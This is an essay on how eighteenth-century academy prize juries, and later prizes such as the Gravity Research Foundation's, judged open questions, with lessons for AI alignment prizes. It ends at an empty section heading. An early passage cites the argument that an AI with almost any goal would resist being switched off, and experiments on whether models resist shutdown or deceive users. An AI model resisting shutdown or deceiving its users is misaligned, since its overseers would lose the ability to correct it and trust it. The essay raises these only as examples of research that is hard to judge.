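# Judging prizes on questions without settled answers: historical precedents and their use for AI alignment prizes

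## What these prizes are and how to tell a good verdict from a bad one

A juried prize is one that a panel awards by its own judgement rather than by a measurement or mechanical test. Some juried prizes reward the best answer to an open question, meaning one that has no accepted answer when the jury decides. European academies ran such contests from the late seventeenth century onwards, on subjects from the causes of winds to the foundations of morals. In recent years funders have offered similar prizes for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

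The organiser of such a prize promises money for the best answer to a question whose correct answer nobody knows. Without an answer key, the jury can rely only on the entries, its members' knowledge and whatever rules the organiser wrote beforehand. It must still choose a winner by a fixed date or refuse to choose one, and the losers will read the winning entry afterwards. The academies judged prizes under these conditions for more than a century, and enough time has passed to see how some of their verdicts turned out.

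### What could settle the question later

Open questions differ in what could settle them. For some, it is a proof. In 1786 the Berlin Academy gave its prize for a clear and precise theory of mathematical infinity. Part of that task was finding the right definitions, but once those are fixed, mathematicians can check line by line what follows from them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems depend more purely on proof, and the institute pays only after mathematicians have generally accepted a solution.

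For other questions it is an observation. The Berlin prize of 1756 was for the best essay on whether the Earth had always turned at the same speed. Astronomers later measured a change, but it was too small for any clock of the time to detect, so the jury had to weigh arguments about a fact that better instruments could establish.

Other questions can be advanced only by continued argument. One example is the Berlin question for 1763, on whether metaphysics allows the same kind of proof as geometry. Philosophers can discard bad answers to such a question and improve the good ones, and they may even come to agree. But no single result will show whether the jury chose correctly.

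A jury may be equally ignorant in all these cases on the day it decides, but the benefit of waiting differs. An organiser who has asked for a proof can hold the money until specialists have checked it. One who has asked about a physical fact can wait for the measurement if it is likely to come within a reasonable time, though the eighteenth-century jurors would have died long before theirs came. If a question can only be argued about, waiting brings more argument and perhaps some distance from current quarrels, which has some value but does not verify the answer.

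AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and work on it falls under all of these headings. One researcher may prove that an idealised agent will accept correction under stated conditions. Another may run an experiment to test whether a training method makes a model deceive its users less often. But much of the field consists of conceptual contributions: arguments, definitions and research proposals whose worth no experiment or proof yet settles.

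One example is the argument that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The argument is short, but to judge it a juror has to decide whether "having a goal" is a good description of a trained system, how strong any such reason would be compared with everything else that shapes the system's behaviour, and whether some designs would be exceptions. Experimenters can test whether a particular model resists shutdown in a particular set-up. The result is relevant evidence, but it does not settle the general claim, which also covers systems that nobody has built.

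A claim about future AI systems may become testable once those systems exist, much as the Earth's rotation became measurable, but a jury that meets before then is still judging an argument.

### How an academy contest worked

The Berlin Academy, formally the Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences, began its annual contests in 1744 in imitation of Paris. Its statutes of 1746 defined its four classes of members by subject. The Academy's commissioned bicentenary history, *Geschichte der Königlich Preussischen Akademie der Wissenschaften zu Berlin* (Harnack, 1900), reprints the statutes. Experimental philosophy covered chemistry, anatomy, botany and every other science founded on experience. Mathematics included mechanics and astronomy. Speculative philosophy covered logic, metaphysics and morals, and belles-lettres covered antiquities, history and languages.

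The Academy's classes took turns setting the prize question, which was published with a deadline and a reward for the best essay. They normally set it about two years before entries were due, according to *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests* on Kant in the Classroom, a reference site about Immanuel Kant's lectures. For example, the question on the origin of language appeared in 1769, and the Academy awarded the prize in 1771. The 1746 statutes barred the Academy's own members from competing.

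Outsiders entered under the motto system. Entrants left their names off their essays and headed them with a motto, usually a line from a classical author. With the essay, they submitted a separate envelope containing the same motto and their name. Lifschitz and Urmann (2026) write in *Writing to win the prize* that juries across Europe usually assessed the anonymous essays, opened only the envelope with the winner's motto, and burned the other envelopes.

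Kant's entry for the 1763 prize shows how this looked to an entrant. A merchant delivered the essay for Kant, who received a signed receipt dated 31 October 1762. He then learned from a Berlin newspaper that the essay with his motto, a quotation from the Roman poet Lucretius, had taken second place. Zweig (1999), in *1763*, translates the letter in which Kant then identified himself and asked whether the Academy would print his work.

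The Academy enforced its entry rules. Its contest for 1780, on whether the people can benefit from being deceived, drew 42 entries, the most it received for any question that century. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Décultot, 2023) reports that six were disqualified for arriving late and four because their authors had signed them.

The class that set the question also judged the answers, and its members referred to the essays by code numbers. The Academy announced the result at a public meeting. In 1755 this was the yearly assembly in honour of the king's accession, attended by a prince and foreign ministers, and a Zurich newspaper reported the result. The winner received 50 ducats, given from 1747 as a gold medal.

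An essay that came close could receive the accessit, an honourable mention without money. A jury could give several, and six entrants received one in the contest on the origin of language. The Academy printed the winning essay and often the accessit essays beside it, as it did with Kant's. For many entrants, being published mattered more than the money. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *A brief history of prize questions* describes the money as merely symbolic next to the rare chance to publish. Kant's letter supports this, since he wanted scholars to examine his method and thought that the authority of a learned society would encourage them to do so.

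Harnack counted 45 questions set under Frederick the Great, who reigned from 1740 to 1786. Twenty came from the two scientific classes and 25 from the philosophical and literary ones. Kant in the Classroom reports that 38 of the questions attracted winning essays, but Harnack counted 38 crowned essays, not 38 questions with winners. The Academy split its prize between two essays in 1778, 1780 and 1784, so probably only about 35 questions found a winner and about ten did not. Each contest seems to have normally drawn about a dozen entries. Germans wrote 26 of the 38 crowned essays. Protestant clergymen wrote ten, which is some evidence that the contests reached well beyond professional scholars.

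### From praise of the king to open questions

The French contests were older than the Berlin ones, and their juries at first had a much easier task. When the Académie française introduced its competitions in 1670, entrants wrote poems and orations in praise of Louis XIV or on traditional themes of religion and morals. Entrants did not have to answer an open question, so the jury only had to decide who had written best, which its members knew how to do.

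Café Lumières' *What Can We Know?*, an essay by the historian Martin Urmann, traces how the range of subjects widened as more academies opened. The Academy of Bordeaux set scientific prize questions from 1715, and the Académie royale des sciences in Paris did so from 1720. The Académie des inscriptions et belles-lettres added historical contests in 1734. From the 1730s the academies also set questions about the state of knowledge itself. The Academy of Dijon posed the most famous of these for its 1750 prize, asking whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau won with the essay that made his name. In 1754 the Academy of Pau invited essays on whether the growing number of scholarly works did more good than harm to science and literature.

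The number of contests in France also grew, from 48 in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 618 in the 1780s. More than 12,000 people had taken part by the time the revolutionary government abolished the academies' competitions in 1793.

The contests kept their old standards when their subjects changed. Urmann (2022) argues in the conference report *Emulation, Fame, and Knowledge Transfer* that the rhetorical tradition of the verbal duel persisted in them throughout the century. The report also summarises Maria Florutau's research on two Dutch societies, whose juries consistently judged essays more by how well they addressed the question than by which side they took. The juries also considered whether the public could follow an essay and whether the decision would make the society look fair. After balancing these concerns, they often chose an essay that was nobody's first choice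 but that everyone could accept.

That is a sensible way to judge when nobody knows the truth, but it means that even an impeccable jury may not choose the best answer. Lifschitz and Urmann warn against reading prize essays as sincere statements of opinion, because contestants tried to guess why an academy had chosen its question and wrote what they thought the jury wanted to read. A jury that wants honest answers therefore has to consider what entrants could infer from its question about the jury's preferences.

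### Four tests of a verdict

If nobody could check the winning answer, we need another way to judge whether the jury did well. Here, a respected verdict means one that informed people accepted as fair when the jury gave it and that later experts still find defensible. Four tests help identify one, and the Berlin prize of 1755 is a good case to try them on because it went so badly.

That year's question was about the doctrine that everything is good, which the Academy attributed to the poet Alexander Pope. Everyone understood that the target was the philosopher Leibniz, who had argued that this is the best of all possible worlds. A. F. Reinhard, a legal official, won the prize for an attack on Leibniz's position.

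The most immediate test of a verdict is whether contemporaries accept it, and this verdict failed. Critics across the German-speaking world complained that the Academy had crowned a mediocre essay, and the writers Gotthold Ephraim Lessing and Moses Mendelssohn published an anonymous satire about the affair. These complaints count for somewhat less because Leibniz's supporters had been angry since 1753, when they first saw the question, and would probably have disliked any winner who attacked him. An objection is stronger evidence against a jury when it comes from someone with no side in the dispute, or when it concerns the quality of the essay and would apply whichever side the essay took.

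The judgement of later experts helps to separate these two complaints. Harnack, writing a century and a half afterwards, thought that the Academy's president Maupertuis and his ally Merian had been right that Leibniz's speculations went far beyond what anyone could establish scientifically. He still dismissed Reinhard's essay as insignificant and full of quibbles. So a later expert can share a jury's doubts about a doctrine and condemn its choice of essay, and the jury should be judged on that choice. Harnack was writing for the Academy itself, which makes his criticism more credible than a rival's would be. But later experts know which ideas flourished, so it is fairer to ask whether the choice was defensible given what the jurors could have known.

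A jury can also err by choosing a weak entry or passing over a strong one. Reinhard is the standard example of a weak winner. The Berlin contest of 1747 is an example of a jury passing over a strong entry. Its subject was monads, the simple substances that Leibniz thought made up the world. The prize went to an opponent of the theory, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who had helped decide it, later admitted that the jury had wronged a Leibnizian entrant who should have shared the prize. Rousseau sent his essay on the origin of inequality to Dijon for the prize of 1754. It did not win, but it became one of the most famous works of the century.

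The Rousseau case is less clear than it looks. Fame shows that an essay mattered, but a jury looking for a sound answer to its question might reasonably have preferred another essay. Euler's admission is better evidence because he had read the entries as a judge and had been on the winning side.

Weak winners are much easier to find than strong losers, because the academy printed the winning essay and anyone could judge it. The academy usually left a rejected essay unpublished and burned its author's name, and Harnack notes that even authors who had received the accessit seldom came forward. Any count of strong losers is therefore a minimum. An organiser who looks only at published criticism will worry too much about choosing a weak winner and too little about rejecting a good entry that nobody outside the jury saw.

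One test of a prize is whether able people kept entering, since that is harder to fake than praise. Entrants give up months of work, and those with a reputation risk it, so they have reason to avoid a jury they think incompetent or corrupt. By this measure the academies did well. In Paris, members of the Bernoulli and Euler families, among the best mathematicians in Europe, won repeatedly. The strongest evidence from Berlin is that Mendelssohn, who had helped to ridicule the verdict of 1755, entered the contest for 1763 and won it, with Kant among his competitors. Johann Gottfried Herder won three Berlin prizes between 1771 and 1780 and lost another in between.

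An author with little faith in the judges could still enter a contest for the chance to be published and read across Europe. Staying away doesn't prove distrust either. Kant wrote on four of the Berlin questions but apparently submitted only one essay, and he told the Academy that he had barely finished it in time. A sudden fall in the number of good entrants after a disputed award would be a stronger sign of distrust than the number in any one year.

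The tests can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. The 1755 verdict failed the first three but did not deter Mendelssohn from competing later. An academy with high standing and something valuable to offer could evidently survive one bad award.

### Famous contests are a biased sample

Most of the contests that people remember are famous for reasons that make them a misleading guide to how well juries judged. Some are famous because the winner became famous, as Rousseau and Herder did, and these make juries look more perceptive than they were on average. The Berlin contests on monads and on Pope are remembered largely for the quarrels around them, and they make juries look worse than they were. General histories barely mention the prizes for essays on saltpetre, arsenic and the inner ear, although contests like these made up much of ordinary prize-giving.

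The Berlin Academy set 178 prize questions between 1745 and 1900, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, and received around 700 answers besides the printed winners, but only a handful of these contests come up regularly in discussions of prizes. Even when a contest is famous, its losing entries may be little known. Rousseau had thirteen rivals at Dijon in 1750, and *Der prix de morale der Akademie von Dijon für das Jahr 1750*, an article on the contest, observes that historians had hardly analysed their essays. Without reading those essays, nobody can say whether the jury picked the best of the fourteen or just the one that later readers valued.

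Research on prizes in general has the same weakness. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence on large prizes, found little quantitative work on whether they increase innovation and an over-reliance on historical case studies. It is hard to know what would have happened without the prize. Assessing a verdict means comparing the winner with the other entries, which in most contests are unread or lost.

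Historical cases can still show how a rule worked in practice and how a particular failure came about, but not how often such failures happen. Nobody can work out from the Berlin quarrels, for example, how often a jury of philosophers gives the prize to a poor essay. An organiser who hears that some practice "worked for the academies" should ask how many contests used it and what happened to the losing entries.

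## Writing a question that a jury can judge

The wording of a prize question determines which answers a jury can compare. Jurors can rank two essays that argue over the same point without knowing which is right. Ranking is much harder if the entrants understood the question differently, or if the best of them think it rests on a mistake. An organiser has to write the question before seeing any entries, so they usually discover such problems too late to fix them.

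### A question with a target

For its 1755 prize question, the Berlin Academy asked entrants to examine Pope's system, as contained in the proposition "All is good". They had to establish what Pope meant by this proposition, compare it with the system of optimism, and give the best arguments to "confirm or destroy" that system. Optimism meant Leibniz's doctrine that God chose the best of all possible worlds, though the question didn't mention Leibniz by name.

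People objected to the question long before there was a winner. *Kant in the Classroom* reports that Johann Georg Sulzer, an admirer of Leibniz in the Academy's philosophy class, tried to stop the Academy from choosing it. The critic Johann Christoph Gottsched published a tract against the question in 1753. He disliked its tone and even the word "optimism", which a reviewer of Leibniz had invented as a term of abuse. *Between Optimism and Anti-Optimism* (Strickland, 2024) describes these complaints and the vote that followed.

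Lessing and Mendelssohn's satire, *Pope a Metaphysician!*, was also mainly an attack on the question. They wrote that a poet and a philosopher had aims too different for the comparison to make sense. The satire is good evidence that the wording was unpopular, but we can infer little from it about Reinhard's essay, because it came out after the award but before the Academy had printed the essays. Mendelssohn attacked the essay separately once he could read it.

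Even the quotation caused trouble, because Pope's "Whatever is, is right" was hard to translate into French. *Kant and the Problem of Optimism* (Krouglov, 2018) discusses this difficulty. "All is good" sounds like praise of each thing on its own, while Pope's English can mean merely that each thing has its proper place in the whole. An entrant could therefore refute the French phrase without refuting Pope's claim.

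All eighteen essays submitted were either for or against optimism. Five members of the philosophy class judged them, including Sulzer, who had encouraged his friend Martin Künzli to enter an essay defending Leibniz. In September 1754 Sulzer assured Künzli that at least three quarters of the judges shared his principles. He evidently expected them to vote for the doctrine they believed.

He was wrong about the numbers. The votes divided between Künzli and Reinhard, and Reinhard won. There are two accounts of how he won. Sulzer told his friends that Formey, the Academy's secretary, had favoured Künzli but switched to please its president, Maupertuis, who was hostile to Leibniz. Another juror, André-Pierre Le Guay de Prémontval, wrote to Reinhard that the deciding vote had been his own.

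Historians have mostly accepted Sulzer's account, but Strickland gives good reasons for caution. Prémontval published his letter in 1757, when the other jurors could have contradicted him, and none did. Sulzer wrote privately to people who could not check his story, after failing to secure the prize he had led his friend to expect. He also described Prémontval as a servant of Maupertuis, although Prémontval had attacked Maupertuis's proof of God's existence in front of the Academy.

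Prémontval's letter is also the best evidence of how a juror used the question. He told Reinhard that he disliked the essay's idea of God. He had preferred the essay partly for its "spirit of research", but largely because it was far from Leibniz's fatalism, which he thought worse. So he voted for it mainly because of the side it took, even though he thought it badly mistaken. If Sulzer's account is true, the deciding vote had even less to do with the essays.

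When a question asks for arguments to confirm or destroy a doctrine, as this one did, jurors are likely to treat their vote as a vote on the doctrine, especially if they already have opinions about it. This jury was so divided that it might have voted the same way on any question about Leibniz. But a question asking for, say, the strongest objection to optimism and the best reply would at least have required every entrant to argue both sides. A juror could then have compared the essays without first deciding whether Leibniz was right.

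### Unexpected answers

Loaded wording doesn't always get an organiser the answer they seem to want. The Berlin Academy's question for the 1751 prize was about Leibniz's determinism, and the Academy clearly hoped for a critique. But the prize went to Abraham Kästner, a mathematician from the school of Leibniz's follower Christian Wolff.

The famous example is the Dijon contest of 1750, which asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Because the Academy existed to promote learning, it was natural to assume that it wanted a yes. Rousseau answered no, and began his essay by asking how he could dare to blame the sciences before one of the most learned societies in Europe. He also restated the question as whether the revival had purified morals or corrupted them. The Academy had not mentioned corruption, but "whether" allowed a negative answer, and Rousseau's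 addition made that answer look like one of two that the Academy had invited.

The jurors did not disqualify Rousseau's essay for its unexpected answer. They may have agreed with him, or they may simply have thought his essay was the best written or best argued.

Four years later the same academy asked about the origin of inequality among men and whether natural law authorised it. Rousseau entered again and lost to the abbé Talbert. Many years later, he wrote in his *Confessions* that he had been sure of losing, because academies did not found prizes for work of that kind. The usual explanation, however, is that his essay was far too long and the jurors stopped reading before the end. If that is right, they never weighed his answer against Talbert's, and we can learn more from the contest about length limits than about the jury's attitude to radical views.

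Loaded wording is one of the few faults that an organiser can detect early. In 1753 people began complaining as soon as the question was public, about eighteen months before the deadline. An organiser can find this out sooner by showing a draft to somebody on each side of the dispute and asking whether it describes their position in terms they would accept. Gottsched would have said no if he had been shown the 1753 question. Loaded wording also shows later in the entries, if nearly all of them take the side it seems to favour or if people on the other side don't enter. The Berlin entries of 1755 would have passed that check because both sides were represented, although nobody took a position in between.

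### Several questions in one

The first two parts of the 1755 question, on what Pope meant and how far Leibniz agreed with him, were easier to judge than the third because the jurors could check the answers against the books. Reinhard did badly on both. He claimed that the two men taught exactly the same system, but he quoted Pope at length and never cited Leibniz. He also badly misread Leibniz, writing that on his principles God must have created every possible substance. Leibniz thought that God had chosen one possible world and left the others uncreated.

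The second half of Reinhard's essay attacked optimism. He argued that if God's perfections determine what God chooses, God is not free. He also argued that an intelligent being can usually reach its main goal in many ways, so several possible worlds might be equally good and there need not be a single best one. Strickland finds this second objection original, though Krouglov (2018), in *The Crusians on Not the Best of All Worlds*, traces Reinhard's central positions to the philosopher Christian August Crusius, whom Reinhard hardly mentions in the essay.

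So the prize went to an essay that was weak on the parts of the question the jury could check. The announcement did not specify how much each part counted, so the jurors could base their decision on the third part. An organiser who needs a question with several parts can avoid this by publishing the weights, or by requiring a competent answer to the checkable parts before the jury considers the rest.

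The third part had a different fault, because "optimism" combined two claims: that God always chooses the best course available, and that this world is the best of all possible worlds. Most people on both sides thought the first implied the second, but Prémontval accepted the first and rejected the second. In his view, God did not create the free beings who make up the world and cannot control them directly. God does the best that can be done with them, but every crime they commit makes the world worse than it could have been.

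Prémontval was dismayed that none of the eighteen essays took a middle position like this. He had tried to suggest the idea to entrants by hinting at it in his books, without mentioning the contest. The book that explained it most fully came out in March 1755, more than two months after the deadline, and the hints in the earlier ones were too faint to follow. Hinting was also odd for a judge, since anyone who took the hint would have had an advantage.

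He was hard on the entrants, who had done what the Academy asked. The Academy had presented optimism as one system to be confirmed or destroyed, so an essay that confirmed half of it could have seemed not to answer the question. Prémontval had voted for the question in 1753 and went on defending it, apparently without noticing that its wording had helped to produce the extremes he disliked.

In 1777 the same class set a much worse question, on the nature of the basic force in all things. It began with a chain of assertions: we observe effects, so there are forces; a force must be determined in order to act; so there must be something real and durable that can be determined. The class then asked for a distinct notion of this force. An entrant who held that one substance acts on another had to explain how. One who held that forces determine themselves had to explain what limits them, why we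 cannot always recall ideas we once had, and how hearing a great composer's music differs from being able to write it.

Entrants who doubted the question's opening assertions had no way to begin an answer. Those who accepted them could choose different branches, so the jury might have to compare an essay on how substances interact with one on memory and musical talent. The class still chose a winner in 1779 and gave another essay the accessit. A jury can therefore reach a verdict on an obscure question, so a verdict doesn't show that the question was a good one.

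When a question combines several questions, entrants tend to answer different parts of it, and jurors praise the entries for different things in their notes. An organiser can check for this before publishing the question by asking two or three people to write a one-page answer to a draft of it. If their answers could all be true at once, the jury will probably be comparing essays on different subjects.

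### A prize for each side

The question about force led indirectly to the Academy's most popular contest. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert thought the question unintelligible, and in September 1777 he told Frederick the Great that the Academy was exposing itself to ridicule. He suggested asking instead whether it can be useful to deceive the people.

The two men had been arguing about this since 1769, in letters that Décultot discusses. D'Alembert thought that people should always be taught the truth, though not too quickly. Frederick doubted that most people could do without fables. In April 1770 he conceded that nobody should introduce superstition into a world that had none, but he refused to condemn Roman politicians and generals who had used illusions to calm a revolt or give their troops confidence.

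In October 1777 Frederick told the Academy to replace its question about force with his. The Academy kept its question and added the king's as an extra one for 1780. After some negotiation over the wording, it asked whether it is useful to the people to be deceived, either by being led into new errors or by being kept in the ones they already have.

This was a better question than d'Alembert's. He had not specified who had to benefit, so an entrant could have answered yes by showing that deception is useful to kings. The final version counted only benefits to the people deceived. It also separated spreading a new error from leaving an old one alone, much as Frederick had done in 1770, since someone could reasonably approve of one and not the other.

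The question still left important words undefined. Rudolf Zacharias Becker, one of the two winners, defined "the people" as everyone who does not study for a profession, which included much of the nobility. Readers also changed the question when they repeated it. The writer Johann Georg Hamann asked about "peoples" in the plural, as though the subject were nations. The Comte de Mirabeau asked whether there are useful errors that nobody should expose. People often paraphrase loosely, so these changes are only mild evidence that the question was vague. But an organiser can easily collect such evidence by asking a few readers to restate a draft question from memory.

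Frederick also ordered the Academy to exclude any essay that attacked a government, a serious restriction on a question about political deception. Becker managed to work within it, arguing that only a bad government has any interest in deluding its people and ending with a plea for unlimited freedom of the press. Nobody can know what other entrants left out, or how many people decided not to enter.

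Half of the prize went to Becker, who answered that deception is not useful, and half to Frédéric de Castillon, who answered that it is and whose position was close to the king's. Décultot describes the division as a choice made from the outset to reduce the political risk, but her note dates the decision to a meeting of the philosophy class on 25 May 1780, about a week before the award. The entrants therefore wrote their essays without knowing that each side would have a winner.

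Kant in the Classroom gives figures for the 33 essays that it counts as eligible:

| Answer | Eligible essays | Judged good | Winners | Accessits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, deception is not useful | 20 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes, it is useful | 13 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The jury thought well of more than half the essays that said yes and only a fifth of those that said no. The jurors may have leaned towards the king's opinion, or the negative answer may have been the obvious one and attracted more weak essays. Unusually, researchers can investigate this, because Hans Adler published a complete edition of the essays in 2007.

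Contemporaries criticised the split. Hamann called the judgement two-headed. Mirabeau admired the king for having the question set, but thought the entries poor and the Academy cowardly, and wrote that it had decided like a congregation of Capuchin friars. The criticism is fair, because an academy that asks a yes-or-no question and rewards both answers has not said which it finds more convincing, and here it had an obvious motive for not saying.

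But a divided jury can more easily pick the best essay on each side than choose between the sides. A juror who is sure that deception is wrong can still judge which essay makes the best case for it, just as a debating coach can judge a speech for either side. A divided prize would have suited the 1755 question very well, since the votes split between an attack on Leibniz and a defence of him.

To get this benefit, an organiser should announce the rule in advance. Entrants can then choose a side without guessing what the jury believes, and nobody can accuse the jurors of being afraid to decide. However, an essay with a mixed answer has no category to win in. For the 1780 question, that could have excluded the most sensible answers, such as one that opposed spreading new errors but tolerated some old ones. The organiser could add a category for answers that reject the choice. If a jury decides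 only after reading the essays to divide its prize between answers that cannot both be right, it has usually found that it can't judge the question it set.

### Answers that reject the question

In 1949 the American financier Roger Babson set up the Gravity Research Foundation. He had hated gravity since childhood, when his sister drowned in a river, and he wanted someone to find a way to block it. On the advice of his associate George Rideout, he offered prizes for essays.

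In its first announcement, the Gravity Research Foundation asked for anti-gravity devices, partial insulators, reflectors or absorbers of gravity, or a substance that gravity could rearrange to give off heat. This assumed that these were possible, which hardly any physicist believed. According to the foundation's own history, scientists showed little interest, and Rideout saw that the wording was discouraging the best of them from entering.

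An organiser who suspects that a question has put off the experts should look at who entered as well as how many did. The number of entries would not have revealed the problem in Babson's first contest. Time's *The Trouble with Gravity* reports that it attracted 88 papers, which Babson read with delight. A businessman had advised him to have a professor look them over, to "take the smell off it", and he brought in a physicist from Simmons College. The first prize of $1,000 went to an essay that described past attempts to defeat gravity, all of them failures, and nobody had explained how to build a gravity screen.

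Rideout persuaded Babson to ask instead for essays on the theory, applications or effects of gravitation. The foundation dates this change to almost the beginning of the contest, but it can't have been complete by 1953 if accounts of that year's winner, Bryce DeWitt, are right. DeWitt, then a young physicist, wrote his essay in a single evening for the money. *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* (Rickles 2011) reports that he later said he had given the foundation hell for such a stupid idea, at least as the foundation phrased it in those years.

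DeWitt argued that gravity, unlike electricity, has no positive and negative charges, so nothing can cancel or shield it. He called the search for anti-gravity a waste of time. But he also gave his sponsor some hope, writing that a quantum theory of gravity might widen the range of physical possibilities and that the field was making little progress because nobody would pay for it. Rickles (2021), in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*, describes this as dangling a carrot. The foundation deserves credit for rewarding an attack on its purpose, but the attack ended with a reason to keep funding research on gravity.

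Serious physicists had avoided the contest until then, but Rickles writes that they entered in large numbers after DeWitt won. By 1962 the winners included Freeman Dyson and Dennis Sciama (Physics Today, *Essay Awards*, 1962). Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureate George Smoot won later. DeWitt's essay also brought him to the attention of Agnew Bahnson, an industrialist who paid for a new institute of gravitational physics in North Carolina. The institute's 1957 conference was among the most important in the field's history. In *The Price of Gravity*, Kaiser and Rickles (2018) credit this kind of private patronage with an outsized part in the revival of general relativity.

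The contest became respectable before its judging was reliable. Richard Arnowitt and Stanley Deser won the 1954 prize with a hoax essay suggesting that gravity could be converted into nuclear energy. They had not expected to win. Babson also kept embarrassing the foundation, one of whose bulletins cited Jesus walking on water as evidence for gravity shields. Rickles thinks the foundation never gained the prestige it wanted. The contest's standing seems to have come from the people who entered it. The new wording gave them a subject they could write about without embarrassment, and DeWitt's prize showed them they would not have to flatter Babson. Both happened in the same few years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

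An organiser can state in the rules that an entry may win by showing that the question is badly posed. This rule is much less useful when the task is to prove a precise statement, as in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem descriptions, than when the question relies on a disputed idea. Someone who offers a prize for the best way to give an AI system the right goals, for example, has assumed that such systems have goals.

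Complaining about a question is easier than answering it. Any philosophical question contains a word that someone can call unclear, and a jury that rewards such complaints will receive a lot of them. The rule should therefore require entrants both to show which assumption fails and why, and to say what a better question would be or what can still be learned about the subject. DeWitt did both in his essay. *Pope a Metaphysician!* did only the first, though Lessing and Mendelssohn were writing a satire and not competing for the prize.

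If the rules don't allow answers that challenge the question, the best criticism of it will probably appear elsewhere, as theirs did. The organiser then has to defend a winner who accepted an assumption that better-informed readers reject. Entrants who see the mistake but want the money may write as though they hadn't seen it, and the jury will not be able to tell.

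## Choosing jurors and hiding the entrants' names

People who know enough to judge an essay on an open question have usually worked on the subject for years and have opinions about it. If they serve as jurors, entrants who disagree with them will distrust the verdict. Jurors with no opinion may not be able to follow the arguments, and will probably ask somebody who can.

The academies' main protection against unfairness was the motto system, which hid the entrants' names. This stops jurors from favouring a friend or a famous man, but not from penalising a doctrine they dislike, because they can see from the essay which side it takes. Choosing jurors is therefore a separate problem from hiding names.

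### A juror who published his opinion

The Berlin contest of 1747 was about monads, the simple substances of Leibniz and Wolff. Entrants had to explain the doctrine and then either refute it with unanswerable arguments, or prove it and use it to explain the main phenomena of nature.

Euler attacked the doctrine in *Gedancken von den Elementen der Cörper* (1746), while the contest was open. One of his arguments was about inertia. A body stays at rest or keeps moving in the same way until something outside it interferes, but Wolff's simple things had an inner force that constantly changed their state. Euler thought that a body that resists change could not be made of things that always produce it.

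Euler published the pamphlet anonymously through the Academy's booksellers, but Wolff was already calling it Euler's in a letter of 17 May 1747, before he heard the result. Entrants who knew Euler had written it could work out what one of the Academy's most powerful members wanted to read. The prize went to Johann Heinrich Gottlob Justi, a lawyer in the small town of Sangerhausen. *Metaphysics for an Enlightened Public* (2012) describes his essay as closely following Euler's arguments.

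Justi may simply have found those arguments convincing. But a juror will have trouble noticing what is wrong with his own argument when an entrant repeats it, and an entrant with a new objection to monads was at a disadvantage against one who repeated the old ones.

The Academy was so divided that it had all four of its classes judge the entries, not just the philosophers. This may have increased Euler's influence rather than diluting it. According to Kant in the Classroom, the Academy's president, Maupertuis, had not read Wolff and relied on Euler's opinion. A chemist or a historian on the jury would have had even more reason to do so. Adding jurors who have no stake in a dispute doesn't help much if they all defer to the same colleague who has one.

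### The protests against Justi's prize

On 23 June Wolff wrote to Count Manteuffel, a former Saxon minister who promoted Wolff's philosophy, that the Academy had chosen its commissioners to be certain of a majority against monads. Wolff's letters to Manteuffel appear in *Der Briefwechsel zwischen Christian Wolff und Ernst Christoph von Manteuffel* (Middell and Neumann, 2013).

By then he had seen a letter from Formey, a member of the Academy and a supporter of Wolff's philosophy, whom Manteuffel had asked for the jurors' names. But Wolff had made nearly the same accusation on 8 June, before he knew who the jurors were. He was sure even then that the Academy must have picked people who didn't understand the subject and were already known to be hostile. His charge began as a guess, and learning the names did not change his mind.

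Wolff also did not have a very strict idea of impartiality, since he seems to have thought that a grateful juror would have voted for monads. He had once helped one of the jurors, Kies, find a post. He complained that people from Württemberg, where Kies came from, had nearly always repaid his kindness with ingratitude, and he wondered whether Kies was an exception.

Wolff's complaint about the essay itself was better. Justi had attacked what Wolff wrote about monads in one book, his German *Metaphysics*. Wolff argued that monads could exist even if that book was mistaken, and that nobody had promised a prize for refuting it. He had developed the theory much further in later works, which he believed neither Justi nor Euler had read. This objection has some force whatever one thinks of monads, because the question asked for an unanswerable refutation of the doctrine, not of Wolff's early presentation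 of it.

Wolff also identified the point on which the whole dispute depended. Euler assumed that extended bodies are real in the way our senses present them, while Wolff thought that extension and motion were appearances based on something unextended. Euler's argument from inertia was a serious threat to monads if he was right about this, but not if it concerned only appearances, as Wolff believed. A juror could hardly decide how strong Justi's essay was without first taking a side on this question, so even a scrupulous jury would have had trouble keeping its own philosophical views out of its verdict.

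The protesters were no more neutral than the jury. Manteuffel wrote on 6 June, before he had seen the winning essay, that somebody must refute the Academy's judgement. He had recently arranged for a keen supporter of Wolff to replace Crusius, who opposed Wolff, as the writer of philosophical reviews in a Leipzig journal. In a letter printed by Middell and Neumann, he also asked Wolff to supply arguments in confidence for people in Leipzig to use. Wolff avoided a public quarrel because Maupertuis was always near the king and could turn the king against him.

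The argument went on in print for more than a year. In October 1747 a Leipzig newspaper, under the heading *Paris*, reviewed a defence of monads against Justi. In 1748 a Göttingen paper, under the heading *Frankfurt und Leipzig*, reviewed Justi's reply to what he called the objections and "discourteous attacks" on his essay.

Maupertuis meanwhile tried to calm Wolff by offering to change or remove anything that offended him before the Academy printed Justi's essay. Manteuffel advised Wolff to refuse, because people would say he had asked the Academy to delete passages he couldn't answer. Wolff replied that he wanted the essay printed as Justi had submitted it. He was right to refuse. The offer was also a bad idea for the Academy, because nobody could have checked what the jury had rewarded if the Academy had rewritten the winning essay to please the losing side.

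The Academy's better response was to publish Justi's essay in a 1748 volume together with competing entries, including defences of monads. One of the anonymous pieces was by the French philosopher Condillac, though scholars did not identify it as his until the twentieth century. Condillac criticised Leibniz's account of monads and then offered his own, which Christian Leduc calls a "negative monadology" in the title of his chapter in *Debates, controversies, and prizes* (Prunea-Bretonnet and Leduc, 2024).

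Printing the losing essays let readers compare the entries for themselves. It also made it riskier for a jury to pass over a good essay, because critics could point to it. Printing did not make the jury fair or bring the losers any money, but it is the easiest protection against a partisan jury. Unfortunately, academies rarely used it for entries that had received no honour.

### Fresnel and the jurors who disagreed with him

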